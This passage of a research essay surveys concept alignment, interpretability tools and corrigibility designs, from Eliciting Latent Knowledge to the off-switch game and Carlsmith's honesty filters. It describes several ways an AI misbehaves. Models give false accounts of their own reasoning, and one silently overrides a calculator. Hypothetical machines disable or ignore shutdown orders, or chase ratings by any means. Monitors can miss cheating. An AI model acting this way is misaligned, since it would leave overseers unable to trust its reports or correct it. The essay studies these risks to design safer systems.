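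Training on human text strongly pushes a model to learn human concepts, so concepts with no human name may be more likely where other training pressures dominate. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents trained together on a shared task. Some agents invented signals that worked almost perfectly but that people could hardly interpret. Others began with human language and drifted away from it when their reward depended only on the task.

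### Teaching a model new words

People often name unfamiliar concepts, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A model represents each word or part of a word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added an invented word to Google's small model Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used 2,100 training examples for each word. Each example was a question that ended with a request for an answer of the new kind, followed by an answer that was, for instance, very short or flattering.

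They then asked Gemma what the new word meant. To check its reply, they put the description or synonym in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. In this table, 0 percent means Gemma's ordinary behavior and 100 percent means that its answers showed the trait as strongly as the training examples did:

| Trait | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
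|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The longer descriptions worked well for most traits, even though the training examples never explained what the words meant. To produce them, Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarized the replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its description of "like" on how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies. If so, part of the result comes from another model's interpretation of Gemma's behavior.

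In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for an invented word that it had learned as a request for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked ordinary Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never seen the invented word, but the same request reduced the median length of its answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same effect on models as another word but that people would not see as related to it. The difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks, since a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing.

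Many of the other synonyms probably reflect how training started more than what Gemma learned. The new word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The new word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "single". These three had almost no effect when the researchers tried them.

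These experiments show that a familiar word can affect a model in an unfamiliar way, but they do not reveal a nameless concept, because the researchers chose traits that people could already describe. The closest exception was a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. People can define this property exactly but have no intuition for it, and Gemma did not learn it well from examples either. With five examples in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers 28 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when it had learned a new word for the property. If researchers ever isolate a real xeno-representation, the same method might give them a word to ask for it, but they would still have to work out what the representation meant.

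### A model's account of its own addition

The researchers could test Gemma's descriptions because they knew what each word was supposed to do. When people ask a model how it reached an answer, they usually have nothing to compare its explanation with. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, which gave Anthropic a way to check the model's explanation.

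The model used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When Anthropic asked the model how it got this answer, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9. It had probably learned to explain addition from human explanations, but training had also rewarded it for getting sums right by whatever method worked.

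Both methods give the same answer when they work, but they would fail differently. Forgetting to carry the 1 always makes the answer too low, in this case 85. A bad estimate combined with the right last digit could give either 85 or 105, so an observer who believed the model's explanation would be surprised by 105.

A few sentences are enough to explain the model's method, so it isn't a xeno-representation. "One number ends in 6 and the other in 9" is an unusual category, but people understand it immediately. The example shows that a model can fluently describe a human concept while using a different one, even when people would have understood an accurate description.

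### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, uses an imaginary vault to describe the general problem. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. People could approve the plans whose forecast shows the diamond in place, but the forecast would look the same if a thief took the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor would probably have to represent the theft to forecast the video correctly.

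To learn what the predictor represents, people train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all these cases right. A translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person who saw the video would believe.

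| Situation | Translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows an empty stand | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a convincing picture | no | yes |

The first two rows can appear in the training data with the right labels, but the third can't, because people would wrongly label it "yes". Training on human judgments therefore cannot separate the two reporters, just as the first 100 choices in the earlier example could not separate the two possible aims. People could add more cameras and learn to recognize the picture trick, but the same problem would return with any trick that fooled the better equipment.

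Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered favoring the simpler of two reporters that fit the data. This could favor the human simulator if the predictor's ontology is very different from ours. The translator would then need a long set of rules to get from that ontology to ours, while the human simulator would need only a model of what people believe, which the predictor might already contain. The researchers also found possible counterexamples to the other methods they examined. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator.

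The question also assumes that the predictor has something close to our concept of a diamond. If it sorts stones only by how they will look on camera, it groups a good glass copy with real diamonds. Even a perfect translation of its representations would then not reveal whether the vault held a diamond or the copy.

### Turning internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a reporter without using human judgments as the correct answers. As Anthropic explains, nobody can directly check whether a description of a model's internal activity is accurate, because nobody knows what the activity represents. The researchers therefore train two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first reads the activity at one point in the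 model and describes it in up to about 500 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The second reads only this description and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which they measure by

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activity, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activity over many texts. The score is 0 if the second network does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

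This gives the first network an incentive to mention a theft that would fool a human observer. If the activity depends on whether the diamond is in the vault, a description that omits this will make the reconstruction worse. A good score shows that the text carries information about the activity in a form the second network can use.

A high reconstruction score does not show that the text means what a person would take it to mean. Suppose a layer has only four possible states, and the two networks settle on labeling them "apple", "river", "Tuesday" and "green". The score will be a perfect 1, but a reader will learn nothing from the labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the score does not require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the score rose.

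A description can also score highly yet leave out what matters most. Suppose the activity consists of two independent numbers, the first either 10 or −10 and the second either 1 or −1, with equal chances. A description that gives only the first number leaves an average squared error of 1 out of a total of 101, so it scores 0.99. If the second number determines whether the model cheats, the description reveals nothing about cheating. This could matter in practice, because Anthropic has found that some of the activity models rely on for complex reasoning is small compared with the rest.

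Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the descriptions by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, which is good evidence that ordinary meaning carries most of the information. This evidence is less conclusive if a language model does the paraphrasing, since the word "lack" had the same unexpected effect on two different models.

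The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these less common. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several points in the text. Researchers can check such statements against the text, but they cannot check a statement about what the model believes in the same way.

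Another reason for caution is how the first network learns to write descriptions. Before the main training, it is trained on summaries by another Claude model, which researchers had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about while reading a text. The main training was unstable without this step, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. If a model did have a distinction with no human name, the network might describe it with the nearest human phrase, without indicating that the phrase fits badly.

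The tool has still helped researchers find explanations to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided early on that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, researchers gave the model a calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own result, and a separate method of tracing causes supported this.

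Researchers can also edit a description, convert it back into activity and see whether the model's behavior changes. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They also changed related words such as "carrot". The edit changed the rhyme as intended in roughly half the attempts. This shows that the description partly captured what the model was using.

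The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a simpler tool that lists the words a model is inclined to say. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in its activity $h_\ell$ would affect the activity of the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

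The average covers 1,000 texts and all pairs of positions where $t' \ge t$. Multiplying a layer's current activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of tokens. The list can include words that appear in neither the question nor the answer, such as "halfway" when one model was counting to five. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

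The lens cannot identify a nameless distinction because it only produces tokens from the model's vocabulary. In its basic form, it also misses concepts that take more than one token to express. It detects a small part of the model's activity. When researchers suppressed that part, models still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but had trouble with complex reasoning. The remaining activity includes things people have names for, such as parts of speech and the length of a line of text, even if the model cannot report them.

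In December, Lindsey (2026) concluded in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and use methods of monitoring models' internal activity directly. More of a model's thinking may now take place without appearing in its written reasoning, so people could miss problems if they read only what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

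## Designs that act safely when a concept is uncertain

People will have to decide how to use many AI systems before anyone can reliably read a system's aims from its internal activity. They may still be able to decide well, because a sensible decision doesn't always require knowing which description of the system is right. The argument goes as follows:

1. Several readings of a system's aim fit everything it has done so far.
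2. These readings predict different behavior in situations that nobody has tried.
3. If one of them is true, giving the system a free hand will be very costly.
4. A cautious alternative costs little, whichever reading is true.
5. People should therefore choose an action whose results they could tolerate under every reading, at least until they have ruled out the dangerous ones.

Such an action is a fail-safe default, like a railway signal that turns red when its cable breaks.

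Suppose a company has tested an AI system that answers customers' complaints, and three readings of its aim fit every test. The company can give the system access to all its computers, or restrict it to drafting replies that an employee checks. The probabilities and payoffs here are invented:

| What the system aims at | Probability | Wide use | Restricted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving customers' problems | 0.90 | 10 | 4 |
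| Hearing customers say they are satisfied | 0.08 | 10 | 4 |
| High recorded ratings, by any means | 0.02 | −1,000 | −5 |

Wide use has a 98 percent chance of turning out better, but its average result is much worse:

$$\text{wide: } 0.90 \times 10 + 0.08 \times 10 + 0.02 \times (-1{,}000) = -10.2$$

$$\text{restricted: } 0.90 \times 4 + 0.08 \times 4 + 0.02 \times (-5) = 3.82$$

Wide use is the better choice only if the probability of the ratings aim is below about 0.6 percent. As in the example of the 101 choices, more tests of the same kind can't lower that probability. A test that revealed the true aim in advance would raise the average to 9.7, so it would be worth up to 5.88 to the company.

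If nobody at the company thinks of the ratings aim, the two remaining readings agree and wide use comes out ahead by 10 to 4, and nothing in the calculation shows that a reading is missing. The fourth premise can also fail, because stopping does little harm when a system is drafting letters but can do a lot when it is landing a plane.

### Whose concepts are in doubt

In this example, people are uncertain about the machine's concepts. They can act on the argument without the machine's cooperation by limiting what it can reach and checking what it does.

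A machine can also be uncertain about our concepts. If its owners tell it to keep customers satisfied, several readings of "satisfied" will fit all the examples they gave it, and it can make the same calculation. But its designers have to build in the caution, so that the machine represents the rival readings, detects when they disagree and has a reason to hold back. Most of the designs that researchers have proposed work this way, and people who rely on one still have to judge whether the machine is uncertain about the right things.

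A machine can misjudge what people want because it misjudges how they see their situation. In an example from *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Suppose the only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly believes is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine that assumes she knew the building was open will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

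### Learners that stop when their hypotheses disagree

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a well-known parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so it had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks under clouds and ask for clarification about such cases.

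One approach is "knows what it knows" learning. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels it has received, and it classifies a new case only if all those rules agree. Otherwise it reports that the case is ambiguous, and a person supplies the label. Given a bright picture of an American tank, the rule based on the type of tank gives "American" and the rule based on brightness gives "Soviet", so the learner asks for a label, which eliminates one of the two rules. If a learner starts with 100 deterministic rules and one of them is correct, it never misclassifies a case, and it asks at most 99 questions because each answer removes at least one rule.

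Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a more direct way to ask. The machine presents the categories it has found, such as tanks or sunny days, and a person picks the intended one or makes new pictures that distinguish between them.

This kind of learner would have stopped at the 101st choice in the earlier example, even if nobody had foreseen that choice, because a rule based on intelligence and a rule based on test scores disagree there. But both rules would have had to be on the learner's list, and the guarantee against errors disappears if the correct rule is missing. In 2016, efficient methods existed only for simple kinds of rules. A version that tolerates a missing rule could need exponentially more labels as the number of features grows. Ordinary neural networks don't keep a list of rival rules, and Taylor and colleagues note that these networks tend to be overconfident.

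### Conservative concepts

A machine that makes things faces a further problem, because it chooses which cases arise. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then telling it to make screwdrivers. If the simplest rule that separates the two groups also counts extremely tiny screwdrivers, the system may make those because they are cheaper to produce. But a system that counts only the 10,000 originals as screwdrivers can't make any more.

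One proposal is to use a conservative concept, one that is fairly simple but leaves out strange cases. The online entry *conservative concept* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept. "All odd numbers" is simple but includes −1 and some enormous numbers. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and includes far less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible but no longer simple.

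The entry's example is a machine that must make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers could show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum as an unsafe example, but it might still classify one poisoned with ricin as safe, and they would never finish listing poisons. A narrow concept based on five good burritos might exclude all the poisons at once. The machine could also plan conservatively, by buying ingredients and cooking them rather than inventing a new way to assemble food. If an unusual step seemed much better, it would flag the step for a person to check.

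This makes the list of rival readings less important, because the machine avoids whatever differs from its examples without having to represent why the difference matters. It still has to detect the difference, though, and a system that represents burritos only by shape and color will classify a poisoned one as typical. According to the entry, a powerful search may also find a dangerous case even within a narrow concept. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative" has a single clear meaning that a machine could learn.

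### A stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar caution to goals that people write down. In its example, a designer named Alice gives a robot a reward for reaching a target quickly and for driving on dirt rather than grass. She tests it on a map with only dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava.

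They instead treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, given the map she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write down a reward if it leads to good behavior on that map:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights Alice wrote for the kinds of ground, $w^*$ is the list she truly wants, and $\tilde M$ is her training map. The features $\phi(\xi)$ are the amounts of each kind of ground on a path $\xi$ that the robot would take under Alice's weights. A larger $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$. Since the training map has no lava, every weight for lava leads to the same behavior there, so Alice's reward gives no evidence about the weight she truly wants for lava.

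The robot still has to act on its uncertainty, and averaging would hide it. As an invented example, suppose each square costs 1 point to cross and the weight for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. A short path covers four squares, two of them lava, and a detour covers eight squares of dirt:

| Weight for lava | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 16 | −8 |
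| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that chooses by average outcome takes the short path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot takes the detour because it chooses the path whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In their simulations, lava covered 5 percent of the new maps, and the cautious robots entered it less often than the literal ones. The cautious robots also avoided squares where one sensor's readings matched the target and another's matched grass.

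The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it labeled some lava squares as targets. When the robot used the raw measurements instead, it could avoid lava without having a category for it.

Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because rewards are only meaningful relative to one another. If the designers give the robot's starting position a value of zero under every weighting, the robot will tend to stay there when in doubt. In preliminary tests, the best reference point was the average ground in the training map, which makes the robot look for paths like those it took in training. Designers therefore have to choose what counts as safe, and a poor choice could undo the benefit of planning for the worst case.

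*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) adapts the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations instead of from a written reward. The method estimates how uncertain the value of each kind of terrain is and steers the robot away from terrain whose value is uncertain.

### The off-switch game

A cautious machine should also let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine designed to do what is best for a person has a reason to allow this. The machine can take an action, but it is uncertain of the action's value to the person, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

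With the numbers from the complaints system, $U$ is 10 with a probability of 0.98 and −1,000 with a probability of 0.02. Acting at once is worth −10.2 on average. If the person knows the value of $U$ and chooses well, waiting is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, because the person prevents the disaster. The machine therefore does best by waiting. Waiting would still be better if the machine were much more confident, as long as both good and bad outcomes remained possible.

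People make mistakes, so waiting can also have a cost. If the machine's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the person lets the machine act, and $\dot\pi$ is how fast this probability rises as the action gets better, which roughly measures the person's judgment. $C$ is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine defers if $\Delta$ is positive. It has more reason to defer when it is less certain and the person's judgment is better, and less reason when the person interferes arbitrarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

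### A machine that has finished learning

One objection is that, by the same formula, the machine's reason to defer shrinks along with $\sigma^2$ as it learns what people want. In the example, suppose the person makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time. When the probability of disaster is 2 percent, waiting is worth 6.82 and acting is worth −10.2. But once the machine puts the probability below about 1 in 900, it expects to lose more from mistaken shutdowns than it gains from correct ones, so it acts without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a machine that can learn from sources other than people might disable the switch, finish learning and then decide.

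One reply is that a machine that has learned what people want doesn't need to defer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether this is a strength or a flaw in the design. It is a strength only if the machine's confidence is justified. A machine that is certain of a slightly wrong concept will stop deferring at the same point and treat the person's objections as mistakes.

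*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. It concludes that designers should not build AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty. That is good advice, but it leaves open how to keep a machine uncertain about the right thing.

### When the right reading is missing

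*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when a machine's list of possible goals contains an error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances, depending on what the person wants. But in 10 percent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

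The faulty machine is uncertain, as the theory recommends, but both its hypotheses favor the risky action. It ignores an order to shut down because it calculates an expected value of at least 2 for carrying on and 0 for stopping. In 5 percent of cases, the person loses 50 as a result. Even if the person always gives the best possible advice, the average result is about −1. More evidence can't fix this, since it will never lead the machine to a hypothesis it doesn't have.

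The original CoinRun agents are a real example of a missing concept. They ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin when it had been moved. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a second agent for help. The second agent had trained with moved coins, and it chose the next move whenever the first agent asked. They tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels.

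At first the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which move to make. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely, but it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then had it ask when a program detected an unusual situation, which worked better. Asking at random moments worked about as well as using this program, and significantly better than asking when unsure of a move, probably because many of the random requests came early in the level.

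To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask for help, this time directly on the new levels. The program given the screen image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal activity asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal activity does not capture the coin's existence. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the agent's estimate of future reward.

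The agent had no concept of a coin, so it could not be uncertain about whether it was supposed to reach the coin or the wall. A machine's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to distinctions that its concepts leave out.

This objection has partial replies. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an ideal learner would detect when none of its hypotheses describes the world well and flag its predictions as unreliable. The learner can also study new situations before anyone tells it which outcomes are good. For example, the algorithm that Armstrong and colleagues tested in CoinRun kept learning in levels with moved coins, though it received no reward information there.

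People can also reserve some probability for readings they haven't thought of. If the company with the complaints system has listed only the two harmless aims, it might give 1 percent to "something else" and assume this is as bad as the ratings aim. Wide use then averages 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, and restricted use averages 3.96 − 0.05, or 3.91, so the company would still choose restricted use. But the company has to invent the payoffs for something it can't describe. If it imagines an unknown aim that makes even restricted use disastrous, the calculation no longer clearly favors either option.

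### Orders that a machine can misread

Telling a machine to "ask the programmers" or "shut down" when in doubt may not be safe, because these instructions rely on concepts too. For example, after the diamond-making agent changes its physics model, it may no longer find anything in its model of the world that counts as a programmer.

Carey describes a machine that watches a person to check its understanding before it acts alone. The person repeatedly picks the better of two actions, but the machine represents both as the same action. Its predictions therefore seem perfect, and it passes its own check. It then always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the machine will ignore every later order to stop, even though its records show complete agreement with the person.

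In response, Carey proposes making the off switch independent of the rest of the machine's understanding. A small, simple module would detect the shutdown order and override everything else, and engineers could check its code rigorously. In the example with the sign error, if the machine always obeys the shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and switching the machine off if it does anything else.

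However, the rest of the machine may have a reason to avoid the module. The faulty machine takes a route on which nobody can switch it off if one is available. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine switch itself off instead of working. If the reward exactly equals what the machine would have received by carrying on, tiny differences decide what it does. It accepts the switch if avoiding it would slightly reduce its total reward, but takes the switch apart if reusing the parts would slightly increase that total.

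*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, where agents can tamper with their own rewards or shut down. It proposes several separate rewards in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after meeting the safety goals. A high reward for the task would then not outweigh leaving the off switch alone. But the safety goals still have to refer to the right events in the agent's model. The goal of leaving the off switch alone depends on the agent's concept of shutdown, even if the switch physically cuts the power and so works regardless of that concept.

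### The price of caution

A machine that stays away from everything uncertain will avoid good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. In the off-switch game, they found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its usefulness, and that the loss grows faster when the machine has more actions to choose from.

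Requests for help take up people's time, so a useful machine has to ask about the right things. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for agents that must decide when to hand control to an expert without having interacted with one during training.

Current language models have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some of the gaps concerned what an ordinary concept covers, such as which countries count as the Middle East or how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". The models could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those that addressed one of the gaps.

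Models from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to work out what to ask. They usually filled the gaps with confident assumptions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 14 percent.

Trinh and colleagues also penalized needless questions. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it resolved and the share of its questions that were relevant. A model that resolved 80 percent of the gaps but asked 50 questions, only 8 percent of them relevant, would score 14.5 percent. When they trained a smaller model to score well on this measure, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. Training may therefore be able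 to correct too much or too little caution. But this training relied on people who knew where the gaps were, and nobody has a list of the unnoticed differences between people's concepts and a machine's.

### An AI that answers but does not act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to avoid much of this problem by building AI that has no aims of its own to misread. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls their proposal Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty, so the system could keep several theories when the data fit more than one. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents propose to do.

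In the complaints example, a guardrail might estimate a 2 percent chance that wide use would do serious harm, and block wide use if the company had set a limit of 0.1 percent. The guardrail would not be rewarded for high ratings. This design keeps the judgment about danger separate from the system whose aims are in doubt, which none of the self-restraining designs can do.

The 2025 paper argues for building such a system but does not report tests of a complete one. A guardrail of this kind would also need the right concept of harm. Even with no aims, it could make the same kind of mistake as KataGo, judging nearly every case correctly but being confidently wrong about a rare one. Its theories would also have to include the dangerous possibility, so a missing reading is as much of a problem for a scientist as for an agent.

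### Carlsmith's alternative

Joe Carlsmith argues that a system's motives can be safe without closely matching human concepts. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems will acquire strange, inhuman drives with catastrophic results. Carlsmith thinks strange drives are quite likely, but that what matters is how they make a system behave on the inputs it actually receives.

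Suppose one AI refuses to lie because it cares about honesty, and another because it cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agreed with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the first AI is safe, the second may be too, provided the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations the AIs actually encounter. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest and still both be trustworthy at work. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, but they can still recognize cats reliably enough in new photographs.

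How accurate a concept needs to be depends on what a system uses it for. A machine that fills the world with whatever best fits its concept of happiness needs an extremely accurate concept, because it searches for extreme cases. Carlsmith wants AI systems to use concepts like honesty as filters instead. Such a system follows its instructions and rejects any action that its filter rules out, without trying to find the most honest action. It only has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, which Carlsmith expects to be much less sensitive to small errors in the concept.

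This is an advantage over designs that need the correct reading of a goal, but it weakens when the system is also pursuing something else. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest act in 10,000. A system that meets 1,000 opportunities to lie has about a 90 percent chance of rejecting them all. But a system that searches a million dishonest plans for a profitable one will find about 100 that schmonesty permits. The rings KataGo misjudged were similarly rare until an adversary looked for them, and here the system itself would be doing the looking.

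Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two main difficulties. The other is how much weight to give the filter, since a large enough gain will outweigh a filter with too little weight, while too much weight may make the system too cautious about breaking rules to be useful. Carlsmith would also restrict what AI systems can do, so that fewer harmful plans are available, and test each system thoroughly at the level of ability it will have in use.

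The argument also assumes that the system is not just behaving well in tests to deceive people. Even without deception, alien concepts make behavior harder to predict, and a filter can stop working when the system's ontology changes. Carlsmith thinks it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to reject power when their drives are alien. He hopes instead that less capable systems, about as obedient as today's, can help researchers find a better method before anyone has to take that risk.
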